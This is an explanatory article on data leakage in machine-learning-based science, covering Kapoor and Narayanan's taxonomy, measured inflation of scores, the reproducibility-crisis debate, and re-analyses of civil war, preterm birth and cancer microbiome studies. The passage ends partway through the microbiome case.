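# Data leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science

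## What is data leakage, and how does it make a model look better than it is?

Machine-learning-based (ML-based) science is research that uses a machine-learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. For example, a team might train a model to forecast civil wars, find that it does so well, and conclude that civil wars are more predictable than older methods suggested. Another team might train a model to detect a disease in scans and conclude that the scans contain signs of it. Both conclusions depend on the model's measured accuracy, so they are undermined by errors in that measurement, including the family of errors called data leakage.

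A machine-learning model predicts one quantity, the target variable, from others, called features. In a model of civil war, the target might be whether a war breaks out in a country in a given year, and the features might include national income, poverty and the type of government. Logistic regression, a simple model that statisticians have used for decades, gives each feature one weight and converts the weighted sum into the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. A random forest is far more flexible. It builds hundreds of decision trees, each a branching series of tests on the features, and predicts the outcome that most of the trees predict.

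A flexible model can fit chance patterns in its data as easily as real ones, a fault known as overfitting. A random forest, for example, may score almost perfectly on the examples it learned from and do badly on others. Researchers therefore train the model on one part of their data, the training set, and measure its performance on a separate test set, which stands in for new cases. The result is called out-of-sample performance. When data are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and tests the model on each part in turn after training it on the others. A common measure of performance is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case (a war, say) above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

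A test score indicates how well a model will do on new cases only if the test set resembles those cases and the model was built without information from it. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines data leakage as a spurious relationship between the features and the target variable that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. The relationship usually appears in both the training and test data but does not hold in the world the claim is about, so a model that relies on it does well on the test and would fail on new cases. Rerunning the code on the same data does not expose the problem, because it produces the same wrong score. For that reason, Kapoor and Narayanan call a finding reproducible only if its code and data are available and the analysis is correct.

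They distinguish ML-based science from modelling contests and engineering, where leakage is also a concern. In a contest, a third party holds the test data until the end, so entrants cannot contaminate it, whereas a scientist usually has the whole dataset while building the model. In engineering, a company can deploy a model on a small scale to see whether it fails, and a rough estimate of its accuracy is often enough. Many scientific models are never deployed, and a scientific claim may depend on a small difference in accuracy between two models.

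Even when a third party withholds the answers from contest entrants, the data it releases may contain clues to them. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012), the first thorough treatment of the subject, cited controversies over two public contests, one of them the IJCNN 2011 Social Network Challenge. Narayanan was on the team that won that contest, which it did by de-anonymising the data.

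### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan sort the errors they found into three groups, with eight types in all.

The first group is poor separation of training and test data. In the crudest form, the researcher has no test set and reports the model's accuracy on the same cases used to fit it. A 2001 review of 15 papers on family relations found this basic error in all 15, according to *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a Princeton University website where Kapoor and Narayanan keep a running list of such reviews.

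Joint pre-processing is an easier mistake to make without noticing. Researchers clean and reshape their data before training, and if they do this before splitting it into training and test sets, information can pass between the two. For example, when one outcome is rare, researchers often oversample, adding copies or near-copies of the rare cases until the classes balance. If they oversample before the split, versions of the same case end up in both sets, and the model is tested on versions of cases it memorised in training.

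Joint feature selection, which uses the training and test data together, can inflate a model's score through chance. When a dataset has hundreds of candidate features and few cases, some features will track the outcome by luck. If the researcher picks the best ones using all the data, the choice favors features that happen to match the outcome in the test cases, so the model scores better on those cases than it would on new ones. *Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024) describes this error in a prominent 2017 study that predicted suicidal thoughts in young people. With the error corrected, the model had no predictive power. The 2017 paper, since retracted, had collected 254 citations.

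The last type in this group is duplicates, where a record appears twice in the data and ends up in both the training and test sets. Reviewers have reported it in toxicology and dermatology. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) measured the effect by copying a fifth of the test cases into the training set across eight datasets. AUC rose by 1.5 percentage points on average, but by 2.6 points for random forests and only 0.7 for logistic regression. Leakage can therefore distort comparisons between models as well as inflate all their scores, because more flexible models are often better able to memorise the training data.

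The second group has a single type, illegitimate features. The training and test data may be split perfectly, but the model receives inputs it should not have. One study predicted hypertension partly from whether patients took drugs for hypertension. That information is not available for a new, undiagnosed patient, and when it is available, the prediction is trivial. Kapoor and Narayanan do not subdivide this group, because no general rule can determine which features are legitimate, and deciding requires knowledge of the field.

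In the third group, the test set comes from a different distribution than the cases the claim is about. Temporal leakage is one example. A model meant to predict the future should be tested on cases that come later than its training cases. Ordinary cross-validation shuffles the dates, so the model may be trained on data from 2010 and tested on data from 2005. A review of 58 software-engineering papers that used issue-tracking data found time-related errors in 11. The effect depends on how much conditions change between the training and test periods. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) found that temporal leakage added 0.023 to the AUC on average in datasets where conditions drifted over time, and almost nothing in the others.

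Leakage also occurs when the training and test samples are not independent. In one study, researchers wanted to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but their training and test sets contained different images of the same patients. A model can do well on such a test by recognising the patient. Whether this counts as an error depends on the claim. The split would have been fine if the researchers had wanted only to make predictions about further images from patients already in the training set.

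The eighth type is sampling bias, where the researcher tests the model on an unrepresentative sample. One study that used machine learning to diagnose autism left out borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose, so its score was a poor measure of how well the model would perform on the general population.

### A worked example: how missing data can raise a score

Imputation fills in missing values with estimates from the rest of the data. It is routine, but it caused the leakage in three of the civil war papers that Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), the preprint of their paper, uses a small simulation to show how imputation can go wrong.

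The dataset has 2,000 cases, 1,000 of peace and 1,000 of war, and one feature, called *gdp*. For peace cases, the value of *gdp* comes from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For war cases, the mean is 1. (This makes the countries at war richer, the reverse of what we would expect, but the direction makes no difference.) A random forest is trained on half the cases and tested on the other half.

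The two bell curves overlap heavily, which limits how accurate a model without leakage can be. The best rule is to guess "war" whenever *gdp* is above 0.5, the midpoint, and it is right with probability 0.69 for both kinds of case. So no such model can have an expected accuracy above about 69%, and a random forest would probably do a bit worse.

Now delete 95% of the *gdp* values at random. Of the 1,000 test cases, about 50 still have a value, and on those the best rule is right 69% of the time. For the other 950 there is nothing to go on but a coin toss. The honest ceiling is therefore

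0.05 × 0.69 + 0.95 × 0.50 ≈ 0.51,

or barely better than guessing.

Kapoor and Narayanan varied the share of missing values from 0% to 95% in five-point steps and ran the whole procedure 100 times. They filled in the missing values for the training and test cases together, using the method from one of the civil war papers, and found that measured accuracy rose as the share of missing values increased.

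The explanation is in how the method works. It is a tool called rfImpute, written for the statistical language R, and R Documentation's *Missing Value Imputations by randomForest* lists the outcome as a required input, with no gaps allowed. In the civil war paper the researchers had also put the outcome among the features. With training and test cases in one pot, the tool therefore has the answers to the test. It then goes through these steps:

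1. It fills every gap with the same rough value, the median of the known ones, here about 0.5. So far nothing has leaked, because war and peace cases get the same number.
2. It grows a random forest on the completed data and counts how often each pair of cases ends up at the end of the same branch. Since the outcome is one of the features, the trees split on it, and war cases end up mostly with other war cases.
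3. It replaces each filled-in value with a weighted average of the values that were never missing, and cases that often shared a branch get the most weight. For a war case those are mainly other war cases, so its new value moves towards 1. For a peace case it moves towards 0.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 several times.

By the end, about 1,900 of the 2,000 *gdp* values have been replaced with numbers derived from the outcome. The real values for war and peace overlapped heavily, but the filled-in ones cluster around two separate numbers, one for each outcome. The model learns these clusters from the training set and uses them to predict the outcome in the test set, where the same clusters appear. If the clusters separated perfectly, it would get all 950 of the filled-in test cases right and about 69% of the remaining 50, for a measured accuracy of around 98% on data that support 51%. More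 missing data raises the score because each deleted value is replaced with one that indicates the outcome more reliably.

The researcher can fix this by building the imputation from the training cases alone and applying it to the test cases without using their outcomes. But mixing training and test cases does little harm by itself here. If the researcher had stopped after step 1 and filled every gap with the median of all 2,000 cases, that would also have broken the rule about separation, but it could not have helped the model distinguish war from peace. Sharma's experiments fit this. With a fifth of the values missing, imputing the median from training and test cases together changed the AUC by about a tenth of a percentage point and, if anything, lowered it. Replacing each category of a meaningless feature with the average outcome of its members, including test cases, raised the AUC by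 2.4 points. The increase was 5.9 points when each category had only about two members, so that a case's own outcome made up much of the average.

Roth found the same divide across 2,047 datasets. Rescaling features and similar steps on the full data never raised the AUC by more than 0.005, while choosing among models by their test-set scores raised it by 0.040. Both sets of experiments used ordinary tables of independent cases, so they provide little evidence about scans or repeated measurements of one patient. They suggest that knowing leakage occurred reveals very little about how large its effect is, and that the first thing to ask about a suspect step is whether it used the outcome.

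### How wide should the term be?

Kaufman and colleagues defined leakage as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". They thought earlier writing on leakage was too narrow because it missed cases in which the examples are not independent of one another. As a remedy, they proposed learn-predict separation, which means keeping what the model learns from strictly apart from what it has to predict.

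Kapoor and Narayanan count sampling bias as leakage, which they acknowledge earlier work did not. They include it because it has the same cause as the other types, a spurious correlation between features and outcome, and the same effect, an overestimate of performance. The autism study fits this definition, because leaving out borderline cases made symptoms and diagnosis match more closely in the sample than they do in the population. The wider definition also suits science better than it suits contests. A contest's test set defines the task, so it can hardly be the wrong one, but a scientific claim is about patients or countries, and a test set that misrepresents them invalidates the claim however carefully the researcher split the data.

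Apicella and colleagues argue that such cases are not leakage, because no knowledge passes from the test data into training. They consider the evaluation biased, and write that leakage is only one possible cause of such bias. They say the same of trying many models on one test set, which other authors classify as leakage.

They have a point, because the problems need different fixes. Splitting the data earlier prevents joint imputation but doesn't make a sample representative. The boundary of the wider term is also unclear. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish leakage from a model's failure to carry over to a similar but distinct population, but one of their own examples could be either. Models that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays did worse on another's because the hospitals produced their images slightly differently. Testing such a model on the first hospital's images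 is sound if the researchers claim only to detect pneumonia there, but it counts as leakage if they claim to detect pneumonia in general.

Sources still define data leakage differently. UCSB Library's *Data leakage*, a lesson updated in January 2025, teaches the narrower sense, which is information in training that would not be available at prediction time. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, the documentation of a tool for testing datasets, uses Kapoor and Narayanan's broader definition. The choice of definition makes little difference to Kapoor and Narayanan's survey, because only one of the 41 reviews on the Princeton list, in ecology, reports sampling bias and nothing else. Individual papers within the other reviews may still have had sampling bias as their only fault.

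## How many studies are affected, and does the count show a crisis?

Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews in which other researchers had reported errors in work from their own field, and added up the affected papers to reach their figure of several hundred. The reviews range from comments on a single study to surveys of dozens of papers. Fields use different names for the same errors, so no set of search terms would find every such review. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore call the total a lower bound and do not present it as a systematic sample.

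In their July 2022 preprint, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields, drawn from 20 reviews. The August 2023 version in *Patterns* has 294 papers in 17 fields, from 22 reviews. The table on their website, last updated in May 2024, has 648 papers in 30 fields, from 41 reviews.

The count fell from 329 to 294 even though two reviews were added, apparently because the website corrected two of the preprint's figures. The preprint's table includes all 62 papers in a review of COVID-19 imaging models and all 30 in a review of computer security research, apparently on the assumption that every paper reviewed was affected. The website's table includes only 16 and 22. Those corrections remove 54 papers, and the two new reviews, both in neuroimaging, add 19.

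The website's total was still current when Roth cited it in May 2026, but one of Narayanan's students had already searched further. In a Princeton senior thesis, *The Hunt for Data Leakage Reviews*, Jerdee (2025) used large language models to filter 5 million papers down to 1,000 by answering questions about their abstracts and full texts. The search doubled the number of papers known to be affected, which would put it near 1,300, and pointed to thousands more.

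### What the 648 papers are

The website gives the number of papers covered for 20 of its 41 reviews. Those 20 reviews covered 1,014 papers and found pitfalls in 560, or 55%. One of them, a review of attempts to predict court decisions, faulted 156 of 171 papers for illegitimate features, temporal leakage and dependence between training and test cases. Those 156 papers make up almost a quarter of the total of 648. Without that review, the share of papers with pitfalls falls to 404 of 843, or 48%.

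The rates vary a lot. One neuroimaging review found problems in 18 of 122 papers (15%), while the satellite imaging review found them in all 17 papers it covered. In 11 of the 20 reviews, more than half the papers had a pitfall. The remaining 21 reviews add only 88 papers in total. Toxicology, histopathology, brain-computer interfaces and sustainable energy are each on the list because of one faulty paper, so the number of fields is a weak measure of how widespread the problem is.

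The 55% figure comes from an unrepresentative set of reviews, so it shouldn't be taken as the error rate of ML-based science. Researchers are more likely to review a field when they suspect trouble in it, and Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reviews that documented failures, so a review that found none would not be on the list. This selection also affects which fields appear. Most of the 30 fields are medical, and in a blog post, *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan say they strongly suspect this is because medicine puts more effort into checking its published work.

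The same post calls the total of about 650 "a vast underestimate", and there are good reasons to think so. Many fields have never had a review, and most reviews checked only the papers, although many errors are visible only in the code. For their own entry in the table, Kapoor and Narayanan read the code and found errors in four of 12 papers on civil war. They say nobody could have found those errors from the papers alone.

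But a lower bound on papers with leakage is not a lower bound on false findings. Kapoor and Narayanan write that a reproducibility failure does not mean a claim is wrong. It may mean that the evidence falls short of the accepted standard, or that the claim holds in a narrower set of circumstances than the paper asserted. They also note that most earlier work stopped at identifying pitfalls and did not test whether the claims survived correction. Roth describes the 294 papers in the *Patterns* version as ones whose results leakage "invalidated", which is more than the survey established. (There is also a small risk of overcounting. The 648 is a plain sum over the reviews, so a paper that two reviews faulted would count twice.)

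### How much leakage inflates results

Researchers can measure how much a leak matters by running the same analysis with and without it. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) did this in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*. They tested models that predict people's traits from brain scans, using four large datasets and more than 400 versions of the analysis. The table gives approximate results for one dataset of several hundred young people. Each number is the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

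| Analysis | Age | Reasoning test | Attention problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Features selected on all the data | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 20% of participants duplicated | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Background variables removed using all the data | 0.78 | 0.21 | −0.05 |

Leaky feature selection hardly changed the results for predicting age, which models do well without leakage, but it made a model with no ability to predict attention problems look moderately good. This pattern is especially bad for science because the inflation is greatest where there is nothing to find. The last row shows the opposite effect, where removing the influence of background variables from the training and test data together made the models look worse than they were.

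Other leaks had little effect on the scores. Putting members of the same family in both the training and test sets raised the correlations by at most 0.02, and by at most 0.04 when the researchers kept only twins. But family leakage also shifted the weights that the model gave to different brain connections, which matters if the scientific claim is about those connections.

Leakage inflates measured performance more when samples are small. Leaky feature selection had the least effect in the largest of the four datasets, which had nearly 8,000 participants. Roth measured the effect of sample size directly by drawing samples of different sizes from several hundred ordinary datasets. Choosing the best of several models by its test score added 0.115 to the AUC with 50 cases, 0.048 with 1,000 and 0.039 with 10,000. Oversampling added 0.247 with 50 cases and 0.069 with 2,000.

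Drug discovery is a more realistic test because the leak was already in data that a whole field used. Chemists build models to predict how tightly a small molecule, called a ligand, will bind to a protein. They usually train these models on the PDBbind database and test them on a standard set called CASF. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) compared the structures in the two and found that 49% of the test cases closely matched a training example, with a similar protein, ligand, position and binding strength.

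They then wrote a program that learns no chemistry. For each test case, it averages the binding strengths of the five most similar training cases. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.716 with the true values, competitive with some published deep-learning models. Next they removed the training cases that resembled test cases, along with many that duplicated one another, and retrained two leading models, Pafnucy and GenScore. Pafnucy's accuracy fell almost to the level of the averaging program, while GenScore's fell much less.

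The same leak can therefore account for most of one model's advantage and little of another's. But the cleaning removed almost 12% of the training data, so some of the loss may come from the smaller training set, although Graber and colleagues' own model still did well on the cleaned data. They call the lookup program's drop from 0.716 to 0.653 dramatic, but the remaining score suggests that a program can still do fairly well on this test by relying on similarity to known cases.

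The largest fall comes from autism research. Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, audited a system that combined brain scans with screening questionnaires and had a reported balanced accuracy of 0.999. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on people with and without the diagnosis, so guessing gives 0.5.) They found five leaks, and closing all of them lowered the figure to 0.632.

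Most of the drop came from removing the questionnaire data, which lowered the score by 0.362. In that data, a person counted as autistic if the sum of ten answers passed a threshold, and the model received those ten answers. The researchers had also adjusted for differences between scanners using data from every site, including the one held out for testing, but fixing that lowered the score by only 0.013. Not every change in the score measures leakage, since the auditors also changed which version of the system they reported, and that raised the score by 0.089. A system with a score of 0.999 is also an obvious candidate for an audit, so its drop does not show how far a typical system's score would fall.

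*Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026) is at the other extreme. Pre-processing all the data before cross-validation changed the average accuracy by less than 0.006, because the patients were easy to classify with or without the leak, but it did change which model ranked first. The error might therefore invalidate a claim that one method is the best, though it would not invalidate a claim that kidney disease is detectable from these data.

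Leakage inflates scores by different amounts depending on the dataset, the model and the type of leakage, so nobody can correct the literature by subtracting a standard amount from each reported score. In Sharma's experiments, encoding a meaningless category with leaked outcomes added 9.8 percentage points to the AUC on one dataset and nothing on another, where the score without leakage was already almost perfect. Leaky feature selection added about 2.5 points for logistic regression and 0.7 for random forests, whereas duplicates inflated scores more for random forests than for logistic regression.

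These measurements allow a rough check on whether harmless errors inflate the survey's count. Joint pre-processing is the type of error that most often had little effect. In the website's table, the reviews that mention it account for 154 papers, some of which had other faults. The other 494 papers, about three-quarters of the total, come from reviews that do not mention it. Many of those papers had no separate test set, chose features using the test data, or used features that gave away the answer. Such errors can produce an apparent result where there is none, though how often they did so in these papers is unknown.

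### Is it a reproducibility crisis?

Kapoor and Narayanan's definition of "reproducible" is stricter than the usual one because it requires a correct analysis. The usual definition, which they call computational reproducibility, requires only that someone else can run the same code on the same data and get the same numbers. Ubaida and colleagues reran the autism system's released code and got exactly 0.999, so the result is reproducible in the usual sense but not in Kapoor and Narayanan's.

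Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that there is no consensus on the term "reproducibility", and they have not always used it in their broad sense themselves. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of errors in psychology and machine learning that they both co-wrote, uses "reproducibility" for rerunning the same software and data, "replication" for re-implementing a method from its description, and "robustness" for whether the method works under new conditions. One of the works they cite for their broad definition, Leek and Peng's *Reproducible research can still be wrong*, has a title that only makes sense under the narrow definition.

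The narrow usage is useful because it separates problems that need different fixes. Graber and colleagues could retrain only two of the top binding models, because the others lacked public code, training instructions or data. Sharing those would solve that problem, but it would not remove near-duplicates of test examples from a training set. The survey counts errors of analysis, but a reader who sees "reproducibility crisis" may well think of missing code. "Validity" would have been a clearer word for what Kapoor and Narayanan found.

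They give two reasons for calling this a "crisis". First, the failures are systemic, because nearly every field that has systematically looked for them has found them, often in a majority of papers. Second, no systemic solution is in place, and each field keeps discovering the same errors without agreeing on how to prevent them.

The survey supports the claim that the failures are systemic, mainly because researchers in unrelated fields, mostly working separately, kept finding the same few mistakes. That evidence does not depend on a random sample. But "crisis" also suggests that a large share of what a field believes is wrong, and neither the systemic failures nor the lack of a solution establishes that. The lack of a solution shows that the problem will persist, but not how much damage it does. Jerdee, who thinks the evidence for a crisis is substantial, also writes that the pervasiveness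 of these errors "has not been robustly measured".

In 2019 several news outlets reported that machine learning was causing a crisis in science, after a talk by the statistician Genevera Allen on studies that had used it to divide diseases into subtypes. The subtypes were not reproducible, and the researchers could have found this out by checking whether the groups persisted after small changes to the data. Argamon (2019), in *People Cause Replication Problems, Not Machine Learning*, replied that bad methods were to blame. He pointed to influential studies from the 1930s that claimed large effects of preschool on IQ. By 1940 critics had shown that statistical artefacts could explain the results, but nobody concluded that statistics was causing a crisis in science.

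This is a fair answer to the headlines, but it applies less to Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote later and do not blame the technique itself. They blame hype, publication bias, lack of expertise and the absence of common standards, which are all human factors. They also do not think the researchers were careless, and they mention that Narayanan has had several such failures in his own applied work.

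Argamon's argument also proves less than it seems to, because some tools are easier to misuse than others. Off-the-shelf software lets people build models without understanding them, and flexible models can exploit some leaks that simpler ones largely miss. If many competent people make the same mistake with a tool, telling them to be more careful is unlikely to be enough. Critics of psychology made a similar case about significance tests, the standard check on whether a result could be due to chance. Argamon thinks blaming those tests is the same error.

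The obvious comparison is with psychology's replication crisis. Hullman and colleagues liken leakage to psychologists' familiar mistake of using the same data both to choose a model and to judge how well it fits. They also see similar incentives in the two fields. A psychologist may try analyses until one is statistically significant, and a machine-learning researcher may adjust a model or its evaluation until it beats the previous best. But the evidence is different. Psychologists repeated published experiments and many of the effects failed to appear, whereas for most of the 648 papers the survey has only a reviewer's report of a pitfall.

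*The worst of both worlds* suggests that machine learning may have an advantage in recovering, because its researchers devise methods to overcome weaknesses once they are exposed. That describes people who build algorithms and compete on shared tests, but it is less clear that it applies to a doctor or political scientist who uses an algorithm once to support a claim.

Kapoor and Narayanan have a better reason for optimism. Checking a machine-learning paper usually requires only its code and data, whereas repeating a psychology experiment costs almost as much as the original. But the data are often missing. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* cites a study in which Gabelica and colleagues looked at about 1,800 papers in biomedical journals whose authors had promised to share their data on request, and found that in 93% of cases they did not.

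## What was left of the claims once the leakage was removed, and how did their authors respond?

Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors they found in civil war research and reran the analyses. The field had recently turned from explaining past wars to predicting new ones, and several papers had reported near-perfect results from complex models.

Kapoor and Narayanan searched the literature from January 2016 to mid-May 2021 and found 124 papers. Fifteen of these predicted civil war and tested the predictions on separate data, and 12 of the 15 came with complete code and data. They found leakage in four of the 12, all published in leading political science journals. Those four were also the only papers of the 12 to claim that complex models beat logistic regression.

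### Four papers on civil war

The first of the four appeared in the journal *Political Analysis* in 2016. Muchlinski and three colleagues compared a random forest with three older logistic regression models and reported that the forest was far better at predicting when civil wars would begin. Colaresi and Mahmood reached a similar conclusion in 2017. Wang (2018), in *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset*, reported even better results from boosted trees, a method that adds decision trees one at a time, each concentrating on the errors of the earlier ones. Aaron Kaufman, Kraft and Sen also used boosted trees, in a 2019 paper that was mainly about forecasting US Supreme Court rulings and included civil war as a further example. (This is a different Kaufman from the one who wrote *Leakage in data mining*.)

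The table shows the scores before and after correction. The first three rows are AUCs, and the last is accuracy, the share of cases (each one country in one year) that the model got right. Where a paper tested several models of the same kind, the table gives the highest score.

| Paper | Complex model, reported | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, reported | Logistic regression, corrected |
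|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen | 99.0% | 97.4% | 98.7% | 97.2% |

Over 95% of the values in the Muchlinski test set were missing, which the article did not mention, and 70 of the 90 features had no values at all. The researchers filled the gaps by joint imputation, so the imputed values carried information about which cases were wars.

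This helped the random forest more than it helped logistic regression. One of the forest's most important features was agricultural exports as a share of GDP. The values for war and peace overlapped a lot in the original data, but the imputed values did not overlap at all. The imputed values for peace sat in a narrow range that appeared again in the test set. A random forest can learn that a value inside that range means peace. Logistic regression can only raise or lower the probability of war steadily as a feature increases, so it cannot pick out a range in the middle.

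Colaresi and Mahmood, like Wang, split the main dataset into training and test data themselves instead of using that test set. Muchlinski and colleagues had released the main dataset with its missing values already filled in, so the leak was there before the split. About 17% of all values had originally been missing, including half of those for agricultural exports. The outcome had also been missing in 777 rows, which the released version recorded as peace.

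Kaufman, Kraft and Sen made a different mistake. They predicted whether a country was at war in a given year, but their features included other measures of the same thing, such as another dataset's count of civil wars in progress. Another feature, the estimated length of the war, had a value only if a war had begun. They replaced missing values with zeros, so a zero for this feature meant that no war had begun.

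They also compared their models with a weak baseline. Always predicting peace is right 86.1% of the time, because countries were at war in only 918 of the 6,610 cases. Civil wars tend to last, so repeating the previous year's outcome is right 97.5% of the time. After Kapoor and Narayanan removed the leaky features, no model did better than that. Even before the correction, boosted trees had beaten logistic regression by only 0.3 percentage points, or about 20 cases.

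After correction, these models still predicted much better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.75 or 0.82. But they no longer outperformed logistic regression, even though the political scientists who built the logistic models had meant them to explain past wars and had not tuned them for prediction.

### How far the corrected numbers can be trusted

The corrected figures for the Muchlinski paper are the least reliable. Kapoor and Narayanan had to switch to another imputation tool because the original one cannot fill in a feature that has no values. The new tool does not leak, but it produces some odd data, such as different amounts of rough terrain for the same country in different years. They caution that testing a model on data that are 95% missing is not a good idea even without the leak. The test set also has only 19 onsets of war in 896 cases. By a standard approximation, an AUC of about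 0.65 on such a test set has a standard error of about 0.07, so the gap between 0.64 and 0.68 means very little.

The Colaresi and Wang results are better evidence because far fewer values were missing. Here Kapoor and Narayanan kept the original tool, rfImpute, but ran it separately on the training and test data. This may not have removed the leak completely, because rfImpute uses the outcome, and the test set's outcomes could still influence its filled-in values. They also describe the corrected scores as a possible upper bound, since a real forecaster might not have a whole batch of new cases to impute together. But any remaining leak would probably favor the complex models, so removing it would not support the original claims. When they tested Wang's models only on later years, the score of the best boosted trees fell further, to 0.77, compared with 0.80 for logistic regression.

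The small number of wars is a problem throughout this field. Nine of the 12 papers compared models without a significance test or any measure of uncertainty. Kapoor and Narayanan looked closely at one by Blair and Sambanis, which had no leakage but had only 11 war onsets among the 15,744 cases in its test set. Blair and Sambanis reported an AUC of 0.85 for a model based on theories of how conflicts escalate, and said it beat four alternatives. The 95% confidence interval for that AUC runs from 0.66 to 0.95, and none of the four differences was statistically significant.

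The same caution applies to the re-analysis, because the Colaresi and Mahmood test set has only 29 civil war onsets, so few that a modest advantage for complex models could go undetected. The re-analysis removed the evidence that complex models predict civil war better, but it did not rule out that they could.

### The 2018 forum in Political Analysis

Other researchers had already found errors in the Muchlinski paper. In 2017 Wang and another pair of critics independently sent letters to *Political Analysis*, whose staff then ran their own replication. The journal published the letters, the replication and a reply from Muchlinski and colleagues online at the end of 2018. Gill (2019), the journal's editor, introduced the exchange in *Adventures in Replication* and acknowledged that an in-house check of the code had missed the errors.

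Wang noticed that the 2016 paper's text reported a cross-validated AUC of 0.91 for the random forest, but the curve in its graph had an AUC of 0.97. The curve showed the model's predictions for cases it had trained on. Wang redrew the graphs and found that the forest missed many wars. Its predicted probability of war also averaged 33.6%, although wars began in only 1.6% of cases. Wang still accepted the 0.91 and called the improvement over logistic regression dramatic.

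The other letter was more damaging. In *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About it*, Neunhoeffer and Sternberg reported that the paper's supposed predictions for the years after 2000 were drawn at random from the model's probabilities for the old data. The posted code drew 737 of these probabilities and compared them with what had happened in the new data. The posted file of new data also lacked most of the features the model needed.

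Neunhoeffer and Sternberg then tested the forest properly, training it on the years up to 1989 and testing it on 1990 to 2000. They measured its performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is a stricter measure than the AUC when wars are rare. The forest scored 0.43 on its training data and 0.07 on the later years, while guessing would score about 0.015. They had found the problems only by reading the paper and the code side by side, and they asked how reviewers could judge such work without the code.

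Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues replied in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (2018) and admitted two significant errors. The graphs were wrong, as Wang had said, and the team had posted the wrong code and data for the test on later years. They had since lost parts of the originals. They maintained that they had run a real test, and they rebuilt it from scratch with very similar results. They objected that 1989 was a bad place to divide the data, because the end of the Cold War had changed the pattern of civil wars. They ended, "We regret these mistakes, and we stand by our findings."

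They cited two other papers in support, Wang's letter and the one by Colaresi and Mahmood. Both had used the imputed dataset from the 2016 paper, so neither was an independent confirmation, but nobody in the exchange seems to have realised this. The joint imputation was in both the original code and the revised code that accompanied the reply. Kapoor and Narayanan reported it in July 2022, three and a half years after the reply, so the reply does not answer their criticism. They thank Muchlinski, Wang, Kaufman and Blair for quick and helpful responses to drafts of their paper.

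Muchlinski and colleagues had warned in the reply that "a substantively erroneous or even fraudulent paper can replicate perfectly". Their revised analysis was erroneous, yet its result replicated almost exactly. Kapoor and Narayanan reran it and got an AUC of 0.95, close to the reported 0.94. When they fixed the imputation, the AUC fell to 0.64.

The reply's authors also praised the journal for publishing its critics. Otherwise, they wrote, people who correct published mistakes risk angering colleagues and gain nothing professionally.

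### Predicting premature birth

Correcting the leak removed almost all of the predictive power in a group of medical studies, many of which had reported near-perfect predictions. The studies used a public database of 300 recordings of electrical activity in the uterus, 38 of them from women who later gave birth prematurely.

Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, found 24 machine-learning studies of this database and judged the evaluation sound in only three. They suspected that 11 of the others had oversampled the premature cases before splitting the data. Most of the 11 used SMOTE or a closely related method, which creates artificial cases that resemble real ones.

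A simulation showed how much oversampling before the train-test split can inflate a score. The data were 10,000 made-up cases, each with five random features, and a random tenth of the cases were labelled positive, so there was nothing to learn. A model scored an AUC of 0.95 when SMOTE was applied before the split and 0.48 when it was applied after.

They then rebuilt the methods of all 11 studies from the published descriptions, filling in missing details as favorably as they could. Oversampling before the split gave results close to the published ones, such as an AUC of 0.993 where one study had reported 0.994. When they oversampled after the split, the same method scored 0.62, the highest of the 11, and the lowest score was 0.47. Other oversampling methods and settings raised the best score only to 0.65.

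This evidence is circumstantial, since it shows that the error would produce the published numbers but not that each team made it. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) uses these studies to demonstrate a way of checking published scores without rebuilding the models, and it calls the error the most likely cause. Vandewiele and colleagues could not get near the published scores any other way, so it is hard to think of another explanation that would fit all 11.

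There was no public exchange like the one in *Political Analysis*. Vandewiele and colleagues do not mention any contact with the original researchers, and write that they did not want to blame any individual study. One of their reviewers said the errors were quite obvious. They agreed that this was the point, since so many of the studies had passed review at high-profile journals.

### Microbes in tumors

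In 2020 Poore and colleagues reported in *Nature* that tumors contain distinctive mixtures of microbes. They analyzed 17,625 samples from the Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of genetic data from cancer patients, and trained models to identify the type of cancer from the microbial DNA. Most of the models were 95% to 100% accurate. Some worked on blood samples, which raised hopes of a new way to diagnose cancer.

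Gihawi, Ge and colleagues became suspicious because some microbes the models relied on live in the ocean or in extreme environments and had never been found in people. They reported two major errors in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023).

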